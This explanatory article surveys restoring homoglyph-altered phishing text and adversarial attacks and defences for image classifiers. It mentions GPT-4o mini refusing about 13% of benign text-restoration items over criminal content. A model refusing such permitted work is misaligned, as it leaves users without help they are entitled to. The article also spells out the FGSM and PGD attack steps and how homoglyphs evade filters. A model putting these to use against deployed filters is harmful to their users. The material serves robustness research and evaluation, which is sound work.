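The spell checker did much better because it uses the rest of the word. It did poorly when most of a word's letters were altered, and it returned nothing for some words. Character-level BERT uses the whole sentence. BERT is a language network that learns by guessing hidden pieces of text from the text on both sides. The usual version works with tokens of several letters, which look-alikes break up, so the researchers gave it one character at a time. They trained it on pairs of altered and correct sentences.

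The result for GPT-4o mini, an older and small language model, understates its reading ability. The model refused to answer in about 13% of cases because of the messages' criminal content. It also sometimes added or dropped a word. The score compares words position by position, so one missing word makes all the later ones count as wrong. The model slightly outperformed the spell checker on the real messages, with 89.7% against 87.3%, when scored by a measure that ignores word order.

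### Reading the shape first and the sentence second

Lookup tables and OCR both ignore context, but OCR can handle characters that are missing from the table. Lee, Park and Lee (2025) therefore combined OCR with a character-level BERT in *OCR-Assisted Masked BERT for Homoglyph Restoration towards Multiple Phishing Text Downstream Tasks*.

In the first stage, the researchers drew each of 13,488 Unicode letters as a picture, had the OCR program Tesseract read it, and stored the answer. The result is also a lookup table, but a program built it from the letters' shapes, so it covers far more characters than people could list by hand. The table contains mistakes because Tesseract misread some letters, such as ß as K and ð as A.

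The second stage uses context. For each doubtful position, the network picks

restored letter = the letter c with the largest P(c | surrounding characters)

The model learned these probabilities by predicting a selected 15% of the characters in ordinary text. Most of those characters were replaced with a blank, some were replaced with a random character, and the rest were left unchanged.

Suppose the first stage reads every μ as u. It then correctly turns "yoμr" into "your", but it also turns "coμputer" into "couputer". The second stage calculates that m is far more probable than u between "co" and "puter" and corrects the word. The first stage helps even where its guess is wrong, because it corrects nearby letters. Without it, the network would have little familiar text to base its predictions on in a sentence where half the letters are look-alikes.

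The noisy-channel rule would weigh the shape against the context at every position. Here the first stage passes on only its best guess, and the second stage's formula uses only the surrounding characters. If the shape could be p or m but not u, that information is lost.

The system restored 95.16% of the words in real altered messages before it had been trained on any. After fine-tuning on 80% of the altered sentences, it restored 99.59% of the words in the remaining 20%, averaged over 50 random splits. Sentences in this collection average about 17 words, so if errors were independent, the system would restore about 43% of sentences completely before fine-tuning and about 93% after.

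### How much of the score comes from the test

The first result is not fully independent of the test data. The network's training text included no altered messages, but it did include unaltered ones from the same fraud website, so the network had already learned the vocabulary and many of the phrases.

The gain from the extra stages also shrinks or disappears once the network can train on altered text. Lee, Park and Lee repeated the fine-tuning without the training on ordinary text and report an accuracy of 99.74%, above their headline figure. They cite this experiment as evidence that the training on ordinary text is important, but the higher accuracy is slight evidence against that. The earlier character-level BERT in *BitAbuse*, which had no OCR stage, reached 99.84% on real messages from the same source after training on a smaller share of them.

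The researchers also report that accuracy drops by roughly 14% without OCR. Since the earlier BERT did so well without OCR, this loss presumably applies to the system before fine-tuning. OCR would then be most useful when fraudsters switch to new characters for which nobody has collected examples.

Repetition in the data may explain much of the scores above 99%. When Lee and colleagues trained their BERT on just 1% of the real altered sentences, about 266 of them, it still restored 97.0% of the words. With 1% of VIPER's sentences, about 2,990, it restored only 53.2%. Fraudsters send the same message to many people with small changes, so a random split can put near-copies of a sentence in both the training and test data. VIPER replaces letters afresh each time, which makes its sentences harder to memorise. Training on older messages and testing on newer ones would be a better test.

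*BitAbuse* presents the gap between real and artificial alterations as a reason to train on real ones. That may be right, and the Uzbek corrector improved when its artificial errors resembled the real ones. But each network in the *BitAbuse* comparison was trained and tested on the same kind of alteration, so the results don't show how well a network trained only on VIPER's alterations would do on real phishing messages.

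Accuracy also falls as the share of altered letters rises, because the letters that provide context are more likely to be altered too. From 20% to 60% altered letters, Lee, Park and Lee's system lost about 12% but stayed above 80%, while the methods they compared it with lost more than 30%. If letters are altered independently, both neighbours of a given letter are intact 64% of the time when 20% of letters are altered, but only 16% of the time when 60% are. The errors in *BitAbuse* fit this explanation, since most occurred where several altered letters stood together. The network turned "service" into "senside" and "became" into "become", and a spelling check would miss the second error.

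Another limit, which the scores don't reflect, is that the system returns exactly as many characters as it receives. It therefore can't turn "rn" back into "m", a substitution that Unicode skeletons handle easily.

A filter restores text in order to classify it, so Lee, Park and Lee tested their system on four other tasks, including classifying abusive comments, with VIPER replacing 40% of the characters. The system beat both ordinary BERT and a character-level BERT without OCR on all four. Most of these results come from single runs, so small differences may be due to chance.

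### Models that take pictures of letters as input

A model can also avoid the problem by never using code points. *PIXEL-KWS* (Arigala, Gundluru and colleagues, 2026) mentions two earlier examples: a 2021 translation system that received its source text as images, and PIXEL, a 2023 language model trained on pictures of text.

Their own system detects a spoken keyword that the user has typed in. It draws each typed character as a 16-by-16-pixel grey-scale image, which a small neural network converts into a list of 64 numbers. For comparison, the researchers built an otherwise identical version that looks up a learned list for each character code. They then replaced letters in the typed keywords with look-alikes from other alphabets or with digits, as in "he11o", and left the recordings unchanged.

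The table gives the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the system accepts wrong keywords as often as it rejects right ones. In the hard test, the wrong keywords sound similar to the right ones.

| Test and spelling | Character codes | Pictures of letters |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, unaltered | 0.43% | 0.41% |
| Easy, look-alike letters | 25.68% | 2.65% |
| Easy, digits for letters | 13.13% | 9.31% |
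| Hard, unaltered | 9.55% | 9.57% |
| Hard, look-alike letters | 40.85% | 20.81% |
| Hard, digits for letters | 36.01% | 31.65% |

The pictures did not reduce accuracy on normal spelling. They helped greatly with look-alike letters, even though the training data did not contain those characters. They helped much less with digits, whose shapes differ more from the letters they replace.

Replacing every letter for which the researchers had a look-alike, about two-thirds of all characters, still made the hard test twice as hard for the picture version. The network's lists for a Latin letter and its look-alike had an average similarity of 0.785, where 1 means the same direction, while lists for different Latin letters averaged about 0. Two characters with identical pictures would have a similarity of 1, so some look-alikes must have been visibly different in the font used.

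These figures come from speech recognition and may not carry over to a fraud filter, which has to judge whole messages. Unlike a lookup table, the approach needs no list of look-alikes, and unlike a separate OCR stage, it keeps partial resemblance instead of choosing a single letter. But a filter that received only pictures could not tell a Latin "a" from a Cyrillic "а", so it would correctly read the text as the victim sees it but miss the mixture of alphabets that could reveal the fraud.

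### Numbers and addresses that context cannot restore

Recent large language models can read heavily altered text without special preparation, at least when the text is well known. In *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*, Alexander, Juneja and colleagues (2026) asked chatbots to prove or disprove that a nonzero rational number times an irrational number is irrational, a well-known exercise. ChatGPT and Gemini answered correctly even when nearly every character had changed and people had trouble reading the question.

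The models' answers relied heavily on memory of the exercise. When the researchers deleted the word "rational", the statement became false, since √2 is a nonzero number and √2 × √2 = 2. The models put the missing word back and proved the textbook version. In another test, the problem involved the product of 7x and y, with a look-alike in place of the 7. ChatGPT left the 7 out and gave a proof for xy. These are individual examples, but they follow from the noisy-channel rule. Surrounding text can restore a letter when it makes that letter probable, but nothing in a familiar exercise makes a 7 probable.

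Fraudulent messages contain many such items. In one sentence in *BitAbuse*, the sender demands 0.019 bitcoin, and the surrounding words would fit 0.079 just as well. Web addresses and Bitcoin wallet addresses are even less predictable. Both teams working with these messages removed wallet addresses from the data before measuring accuracy, and Lee, Park and Lee also removed web addresses. The scores of 95% and 99% therefore apply to the prose of a message, not to the wallet and web addresses that victims are meant to use.

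A fraudster has little reason to alter a wallet address, because the payment would not arrive. The older type of Bitcoin address leaves out 0, O, I and l, much as vehicle numbers leave out I, O and Q. The greater danger is that a restoration program changes a correct address, as Qwen2.5-7B did with technical codes in the Uzbek reports.

Replacing look-alike letters in a web address can hide the fraud. If a program changes the Cyrillic letters in "pаypаl.com" to Latin ones, the filter will check the company's real site and find nothing wrong, while the victim's click leads to the fraudulent site. A filter can restore the letters in the message's text to work out what it says, but it has to check every link exactly as the sender wrote it.

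## How tiny pixel changes flip an image classifier

A filter can detect a Cyrillic letter by looking it up in a table, but this doesn't work for an altered photograph, because the change can be spread over every pixel and each new pixel value is an ordinary one. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described these altered images, called adversarial examples, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* in 2013. They found that a photograph altered to fool one network often fooled others.

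In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), the source of the panda picture, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy argued that neural networks are easy to fool because they behave too much like linear classifiers. Earlier explanations had blamed overfitting or the networks' complicated, nonlinear behaviour.

### Small changes that add up

A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the pixel values:

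score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₀₇₂x₃₀₇₂ + b

Here the x's are the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image on a scale from 0 to 1, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. Suppose the classifier answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative, and every weight is either +m or −m. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 wants to raise the score. The best attack adds 8/255 to every value with a positive weight and subtracts 8/255 from every value with a negative weight. Each change raises the score by 8/255 × m, so the total is

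3,072 × 8/255 × m ≈ 96m

If the attacker chose the signs at random, about half the changes would raise the score and half would lower it. They would mostly cancel, leaving a typical change (one standard deviation) of

√3,072 × 8/255 × m ≈ 1.7m

The aligned change shifts the score about 55 times as far as the other attack does, although both alter every pixel value by the same amount. For images of pure noise, with every value drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the scores have a standard deviation of 16m, so the aligned change moves a score by six standard deviations.

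The gap widens as images get larger, because the aligned change grows with the number of values, while the random change grows only with the square root of that number. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the aligned change is about 388 times as large as the random one. A classifier that handles random noise well can therefore still be very easy to attack.

### The one-step and the iterated attack

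A neural network isn't linear, but over a small enough change it behaves almost as if it were. The gradient takes the place of the weights. It lists how fast the network's loss, a measure of how wrong its answer is, rises or falls as each pixel value increases. The one-step attack from Goodfellow's paper, the fast gradient sign method, works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss for the correct label.
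2. Add ε to every pixel value whose gradient is positive, and subtract ε from every value whose gradient is negative.
3. Cut off any value that falls below 0 or above 1.

Before the cut-off, the altered image is

x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient of the loss at x)

The gradient can change along the way, so a single large step may miss. The iterated attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps instead:

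1. Start from the original image or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient and move every value by a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Bring back any value that is now more than ε from the original or outside the range from 0 to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

To make the network give a particular wrong label, the attacker lowers the loss for that label instead of raising the loss for the correct one.

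Ten small steps are often enough to change a classifier's answer. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) used steps of ε/5, where ε is the largest total change allowed to any pixel value. With ε set to 0.031, or about 8/255, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network fell from 93.81% accuracy to 0%. On larger photographs from Restricted ImageNet, which covers a subset of ImageNet's classes, accuracy fell from 93.47% to 7.89% with ε at only 0.005. A small network for handwritten digits held up better, still classifying 59.83% of them correctly when each pixel value could change by up to 0.1.

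Both attacks need the network's gradients. An attacker who can't get them can often compute the altered image on a different network trained for the same task, because many images that fool one network also fool another.

### Patterns that people can't see but that predict the label

The linear account explains how tiny changes add up to a large one, but not why training makes networks sensitive to patterns that mean nothing to people. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that many of these patterns do help predict the label.

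"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of furriness. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero after an attacker has changed every image, within a set limit, to make y × f(x) as small as possible. Suppose a feature averages +0.02 for cats (y = +1) and −0.02 for dogs (y = −1), and an attacker can shift it by 0.1. The feature is useful but not robust, because the attacker can make cats score lower than dogs. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so a network will learn this feature along with features such as ears and tails.

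To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only such non-robust features predicted the labels:

1. Train an ordinary network.
2. Pick a target label for each training image and alter the image slightly until the network gives that label.
3. Replace the image's true label with the target label.
4. Train a new network on the altered images, and test it on normal images with their true labels.

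To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. The researchers chose the target labels either at random or by a fixed rule that gave every image of a class the same wrong label. If the alterations only exploited meaningless flaws in the first network, the second network should learn nothing that helps on normal images. The table shows the second network's accuracy on normal test images.

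| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The 43.7% is the more striking result because, under the fixed rule, the visible features point to the wrong answer. A network that had learned to label everything that looks like a dog as "cat" would score below 10%.

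The result with random labels may have another explanation. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that altering an image towards "cat" might also make its robust features very slightly more cat-like. With random labels, nothing else in the visible content predicts the label, so a network could learn from this faint trace. Goh trained a linear classifier on only ten robust features. Its accuracy on normal images was 23.5% after training with the random labels, but 6.81% with the fixed wrong ones. Visible traces may therefore account for a good part of the 63.3%, but Goh found no sign that they contributed to the 43.7%.

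Wallace (2019) raised a different objection in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showing that a network trained on completely mislabelled but unaltered images also did better than chance on normal ones. Learning from wrong labels therefore doesn't require adversarial changes. This may be because a network's mistakes carry information about what it has learned, in which case the second network in the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues might be copying the first.

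The feature account also explains why attacks transfer. Two networks trained on similar photographs are likely to learn the same non-robust features, so a change that alters those features should fool both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the set with fixed wrong labels. The original attack images most often fooled the designs that did best on normal images.

Newer work has applied the idea outside everyday photographs. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) repeats the relabelling on five collections of medical images and finds that these features are widespread there too. In *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) made face recognition networks rely more on non-robust features. If people can't see those features, an attacker who tries to reconstruct a face from the network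 should get a poor picture. The share of reconstructions that a separate network could match to the right person fell from 84% to 6.5%. The networks also became more vulnerable to adversarial examples, as the feature account predicts.

### Attacks that exploit a single network's flaws

In *Discussion and Author Responses*, their reply to critics, Ilyas and colleagues say that vulnerability "can arise" from flipping useful features, not that every adversarial example works this way. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured how often it arises this way in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*.

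They repeated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10 and got similar results, with 62.0% accuracy for random labels and 33.4% for fixed wrong ones. Then they changed the attack so that it fooled the first network but not four others that differed only in their random starting weights. Training on these images gave 11.3% and 7.8%, about the same as guessing. This also counts against the idea that the second network merely copies the first, because the first network gave the target label to nearly all of these images too.

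The attacks that did not transfer were also fragile. Crawford and colleagues applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts they had used in training to the attacked images. Afterwards, 95.1% of images from the normal attack kept their false label, compared with 3.9% from the modified attack. Of the images from the modified attack, 85.7% went back to their original label. The researchers call such cases "adversarial bugs" because the attacks seem to exploit quirks of one trained network.

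To estimate how common the bugs are, the researchers gave the original and altered images to the four other networks and measured how much the average answer changed. They divided this change by the usual difference in the average answer between real images of the two classes. A result near 1 means the average answer changed about as much as it would between real images of the two classes, and a result near 0 means it hardly changed. The table gives the share of successful attacks that scored below 0.10.

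| Budget | Attacks on an ordinary network that scored below 0.10 |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% |

At the usual CIFAR-10 budget, nearly all successful attacks change something the other networks also respond to. Bugs matter mostly for very small changes. On photographs of house numbers, 10.3% of attacks still scored below 0.10 at 8/255, so the proportion of such attacks depends on the images.

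The measure is based on the assumption that anything several networks share is a real pattern in the data. But all five networks here had the same design, so they could also share a flaw that comes from it. The relabelling results make this less likely, because a flaw that predicted nothing about real images would not have helped the new network classify them.

Crawford and colleagues also found that the two weaknesses respond to different training methods. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a network so that its loss stays low even if its weights shift slightly. It cut the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%, but the smallest change that altered the features stayed at about 0.013 per pixel value, compared with 0.051 for a network trained against attacks. At 8/255, the network trained with sharpness-aware minimisation had a robust accuracy of 0.6%, no better than the ordinary network.

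### When accuracy and robustness conflict

If non-robust features help predict the label, a network that ignores them may lose accuracy. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a simple case where this loss is unavoidable. Each input has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature is +1 or −1 and equals the label 95% of the time. Each weak feature is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, plus a tiny shift η in the direction of the label.

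Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. Averaging them cancels most of the noise and leaves a standard deviation of 0.01, so the shift of 0.03 is three standard deviations from zero. A classifier that uses the average is right about 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature.

Now suppose an attacker can change every feature by 0.06. Moving each weak feature against the label turns the shift from +0.03 into −0.03, and the classifier that uses the average is wrong about 99.9% of the time. The same change only moves the strong feature from 1 to 0.94, so a classifier that uses only that feature keeps its 95% accuracy.

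In this example, no classifier can be highly accurate on both normal and attacked inputs. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with error rate δ on normal inputs has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ, which is 19% for a classifier with 99% clean accuracy. The strong feature is misleading for 5% of inputs, and a classifier that makes only 1% errors overall must get at least 80% of those right by following the weak features. The attacker takes an input whose strong feature is correct and reverses its weak ones. The result looks exactly like an input from the other class with a misleading strong feature, so the classifier mislabels it at least 80% of the time. At most 20% of the 95% of inputs with a correct strong feature are still classified correctly, which is 19% of all inputs. More training data would not help, because the limit comes from the inputs themselves.

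Real networks show a similar pattern. Tsipras and colleagues found that training networks against attacks improved their accuracy on unaltered handwritten digits when the training set was small, but lowered it when they used the full set. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ordinary ImageNet networks and found that the more accurate ones were generally easier to fool. According to its fitted curve for the iterated attack, fooling a network with 80% accuracy takes a change only about half as large as fooling one with 70%. The networks also differ in design, so the curve doesn't show that greater accuracy makes a network easier to fool.

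Non-robust features can also cause mistakes without an attacker, because a feature that predicts the label on average can still mislead on particular photographs. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies a set of unaltered test images on which robust networks do better than ordinary ones, and attributes the ordinary networks' mistakes to such features.

### Differently labelled photographs are far apart

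Yang and colleagues asked whether the conflict is unavoidable for real photographs. If two images with different labels were less than twice the budget apart, an attacker could change both into the same image, and no classifier could label it correctly for both. The researchers therefore measured the distance from each image to the nearest one with a different label, defining distance as the largest difference in any pixel value.

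| Images | Usual budget | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test to a training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

All the distances are more than twice the budget. For the last two collections, the researchers had to exclude a few noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels.

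They then proved that whenever the classes are this far apart, a classifier with perfect clean and robust accuracy exists. It gives each input the label of the class that contains the nearest image. Changing a CIFAR-10 photograph by at most 0.031 leaves it within 0.031 of its own class and at least 0.212 − 0.031 = 0.181 from every other class, so the classifier's answer can't change.

Building this classifier would require every possible image of every class. A program with only the training images can compare a new photograph with all of them, but the nearest one may well belong to a different class. The proof shows that a good classifier exists but doesn't give a way to learn it. Yang and colleagues blame the training methods of the time, which either let the output change too sharply around an image or worked much better on training images than on new ones.

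The distances are also weaker evidence than they seem. The distance between two images is the largest of 3,072 differences, so even two photographs of cats will usually be more than 0.2 apart. If someone shuffled the labels at random, images with different labels would still be far apart, except for near-duplicates. So the separation shows that the usual budget doesn't make the task impossible, but it gives little indication of how hard the task is.

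### Why these findings are compatible

The proofs by Tsipras and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues are compatible because they make different assumptions about the data. In the example Tsipras and colleagues constructed, the classes overlap once the attacker has used the budget, so some altered inputs could have come from either class, a form of Bayes error that the attack creates. Yang and colleagues found no such overlap among the CIFAR-10 images they measured, and a person can still name the object in a photograph after a change of 8/255.

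A robust and accurate classifier for photographs may therefore exist even though ordinary training doesn't produce it. Ilyas and colleagues describe a simple case in which ordinary training produces an accurate but fragile classifier, while training against attacks produces one that is both accurate and robust. Both classifiers make the same predictions on normal images, so ordinary training doesn't favor the robust one.

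The relabelling experiments show that invisible patterns predict labels, but they don't show what the patterns are or why photographs contain them. The example with 10,000 weak features shows how a conflict can arise, without establishing how closely photographs resemble the example. A network that has to give up non-robust features might lose accuracy permanently, or it might recover the accuracy by using visible features better. We can't tell which from the measured distances, because they don't show how much data or computation it would take to learn the better classifier.

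### Overlapping features and crowded image space

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) look for the cause in how networks store features. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. Suppose a network stores three features in two neurons, as three directions 120 degrees apart. Lowering the second and third features by 0.1 each raises the reading for the first by 0.1, although the first feature hasn't changed. With thousands of features, many such small effects could add up, as the pixel changes do in the linear example.

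In small artificial networks, Gorton and Lewis found that changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and that training against attacks changed superposition. In ResNet18, a standard image network, they report only the second effect, so it is unclear whether superposition makes full-sized networks fragile or just tends to accompany fragility. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) hypothesizes that training against attacks removes non-robust features because an attacker can easily flip them and because they interfere most with other features. If so, superposition and non-robust features could be two ways of describing the same weakness, the first in terms of the network and the second in terms of the data.

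Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. They collected images that a network assigned to one class with over 90% confidence and measured how many independent directions these images varied in. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, whereas real photographs of one class varied in only about 10. A region that extends in nearly every direction comes close to every point in the space of images, so any photograph of a dog should be near the network's "cat" region. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional regions, down to about 250 dimensions for the most robust.

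In a simplified model with regions shaped like stretched spheres, the expected squared distance from a random image to the region falls from about 500 to about 50 as the number of dimensions rises. A squared distance of 50 is a Euclidean distance of about 7.1, but changing every pixel value by 8/255 moves an image a distance of only 1.74. The model therefore doesn't explain why such small changes are enough to flip a classifier.

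Fragility may also partly explain the measured dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues started each sample from random noise and altered it only until the network was 90% confident. If a network is easy to fool, the noise hardly has to change, so the samples still vary in almost every direction. A robust network requires larger changes, which leave the samples more alike.

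## Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and how far it has got

When Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed their one-step attack, they also proposed training the network on attacked images as a defence. In 2018 Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave this method, called adversarial training, its standard form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Researchers have kept improving it on CIFAR-10, and the best networks now classify about three-quarters of the test images correctly under attack at a budget of 8/255, while an ordinary network gets none right.

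### Training on attacked images

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small after an attacker has done as much damage as the budget allows:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], where no entry of δ exceeds 8/255 in size

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for a training image, y for its label, δ for the list of 3,072 changes and L for the loss. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a neural network, so the training program approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD), the iterated attack from the previous section. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use typical settings. One training step goes as follows:

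1. Take a batch of 1,024 or 2,048 images and add a random change within the budget to each.
2. Run ten steps of PGD, moving each value by 2/255 per step and keeping it within 8/255 of the original.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images and adjust the weights to lower it.

The attack may move a colour value of 100, on a scale from 0 to 255, anywhere between 92 and 108. If the value starts at 103 and the gradient stays positive, it goes to 105, 107 and then 109, which PGD cuts back to 108. Ten steps of 2 add up to 20, more than the range's full width of 16, so the attack can reach either end from any starting point.

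The program has to generate new attacks for each batch because the weights keep changing. If it altered the images once and reused them, the network would learn those particular alterations, and an attacker could compute new ones.

According to Bartoldson and colleagues, a training step with the ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. A rough count gives the same figure. Running the network forwards takes about one unit of computation, working back to the pixels takes another, and computing the gradients for the weights takes a third, so an ordinary training step takes three units. The ten attack steps don't need gradients for the weights, so they take 20 units. The loss that these researchers use takes about seven more because it involves both the original and the altered image, for a total of about 27.

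### The TRADES loss

That loss is TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019 in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. It scores the original image for correctness and the altered one for agreement with the original:

loss = −log p(y | x) + β × Σ p(c | x) log [ p(c | x) / p(c | x′) ]

The sum runs over all labels c, and x′ is the image altered by the attack to make the sum as large as possible. This sum, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and it is zero if the network gives the same probabilities for both images. The constant β sets how much stability counts relative to accuracy.

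Suppose there are only two labels. A confident network gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 on the original image and 0.6 on the altered one, while a stable network gives it 0.7 on both. The first term of the loss is 0.105 for the confident network and 0.357 for the stable one. The second term, before multiplying by β, is 0.226 for the confident network and 0 for the stable one. With β = 1, the confident network has the lower loss, 0.33 against 0.36. With β = 5, the value that Bartoldson and colleagues use, its loss rises to 1.24 while the stable network's stays at 0.36, so training favours the stable network.

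The second term doesn't depend on the true label. It rewards a network for giving the same answer to both images, even if that answer is wrong or the altered image now shows something else.

In principle, raising β trades clean accuracy for robust accuracy. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a paper from the AAAI conference in 2025, tried five values on one network:

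| Value of β | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95.21% | 94.35% | 94.07% | 93.39% | 93.07% |
| Robust accuracy | 71.22% | 71.31% | 71.06% | 70.98% | 70.69% |

Clean accuracy fell by about two points, while robust accuracy hardly changed and ended slightly lower. Most of the extra weight on stability therefore did not make this network more robust. Wu and colleagues note that earlier work found β = 5 best for a different design, so the setting needs tuning for each network.

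### Overfitting and the need for more images

Adversarial training overfits badly. If it runs for too long, the network keeps getting better at resisting attacks on its training images while its robust accuracy on test images falls. A common precaution is to set aside some training images, attack them regularly during training, and keep the version of the network that did best on them.

More images help far more. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training photographs, so researchers train an image generator on them and add millions of its pictures. Wu and colleagues varied the share of generated pictures, drawing on a pool of 50 million, and measured robust accuracy with a 40-step attack:

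| Share of generated pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 20% | 91.28% | 66.73% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

The network does almost as well when trained only on generated pictures as it does with the best mixture of real and generated ones. The generator learned from the same 50,000 photographs, so its pictures don't add information about the world as new photographs would. But they do provide many more examples for adversarial training, too many for the network to memorise.

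### The collapse of one-step training

Since the ten attack steps account for most of the computation, researchers have tried using only one. This often works for several epochs (passes through the training data) and then fails abruptly. The network still resists the one-step attack, but its accuracy against PGD collapses. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025), a doctoral thesis, studies this collapse, known as catastrophic overfitting. In one of its experiments, with a budget of 16/255, the collapse began at the ninth epoch.

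This happens because a single large step works only if the loss keeps rising in the direction of the gradient. A network can satisfy the training objective even if the loss is high halfway along the step, as long as it is low again at the end, because training measures the loss only there. PGD takes smaller steps and finds the high point in between.

Lin traces the collapse to "abnormal" adversarial examples, for which a step meant to raise the loss lowers it instead. There are few of them at first, but training on them distorts the boundary between the classes a little more, which in turn produces more of them. Lin found that penalising these examples during training prevents the collapse. Another of Lin's remedies is to make small changes to the weights during training, which disrupts the shortcuts that protect the network only against the one-step attack.

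One-step training can work at the usual budget if it avoids the collapse. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, gives robust accuracies of 43.21% and 43.93% for two small networks from research on fast training. Madry and colleagues' much larger network, trained with the iterated attack, scores 44.04%.

### Defences that hide their gradients

A network that has collapsed in this way looks robust when tested only with the one-step attack. Some defences also look more robust than they are under stronger attacks. PGD follows the gradient, so it fails if the gradient is zero or points in a useless direction, even when a damaging change exists within the budget. Researchers call this gradient masking or obfuscated gradients.

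The defence k-winners-take-all, published in 2020, keeps only the k largest internal values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, point out that this selection isn't differentiable. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are kept and make the output jump, so the gradient at one point gives little information about the output nearby. In RobustBench's results, a standard set of attacks left this defence with 18.50% robust accuracy. Adding one more run of a gradient attack and 30 runs of an attack that needs no gradients reduced this to 7.40%. Another evaluation found 0.16% on a different network with the same defence.

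Many defences have been broken. Talluri (2026) notes in *AUTO-ART*, a review of research on evaluation, that Athalye and colleagues broke seven defences from a single conference in 2018. Four defences from 2019 and 2020 are near the bottom of RobustBench's list, with robust accuracies between 0% and 1.35%, and two of them appeared at major conferences.

A weak attack can exaggerate an improvement even when the defence has no obvious flaw. Gonçalves and colleagues compared several add-on modules for networks undergoing adversarial training. The table shows three of them on ResNet-18. A3 is the team's own module, which rescales the network's internal values.

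| Network | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 49.12% | 44.28% |
| With CAS | 50.02% | 43.40% |
| With CIFS | 51.30% | 43.65% |
| With A3 | 58.66% | 47.28% |

AutoAttack is a stronger test than PGD. A3 gains 9.5 points under PGD but only 3 under AutoAttack. CAS and CIFS seem to help under PGD, but under AutoAttack both networks are slightly less robust than the one without a module.

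### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack in 2020 so that researchers would no longer test their own defences with attacks they had tuned themselves. Its settings are fixed. Torp and colleagues describe its four parts:

- Auto-PGD with the usual loss, −log p(y | x), tries to cause any wrong answer.
- Auto-PGD with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio, aims for particular wrong labels.
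- FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, also aims for particular labels, but looks for the smallest change that reaches them.
- Square Attack changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help. It uses only the network's output, so hiding the gradient doesn't stop it.

An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Both versions of Auto-PGD adjust their step size automatically, which avoids the common mistake of choosing it badly.

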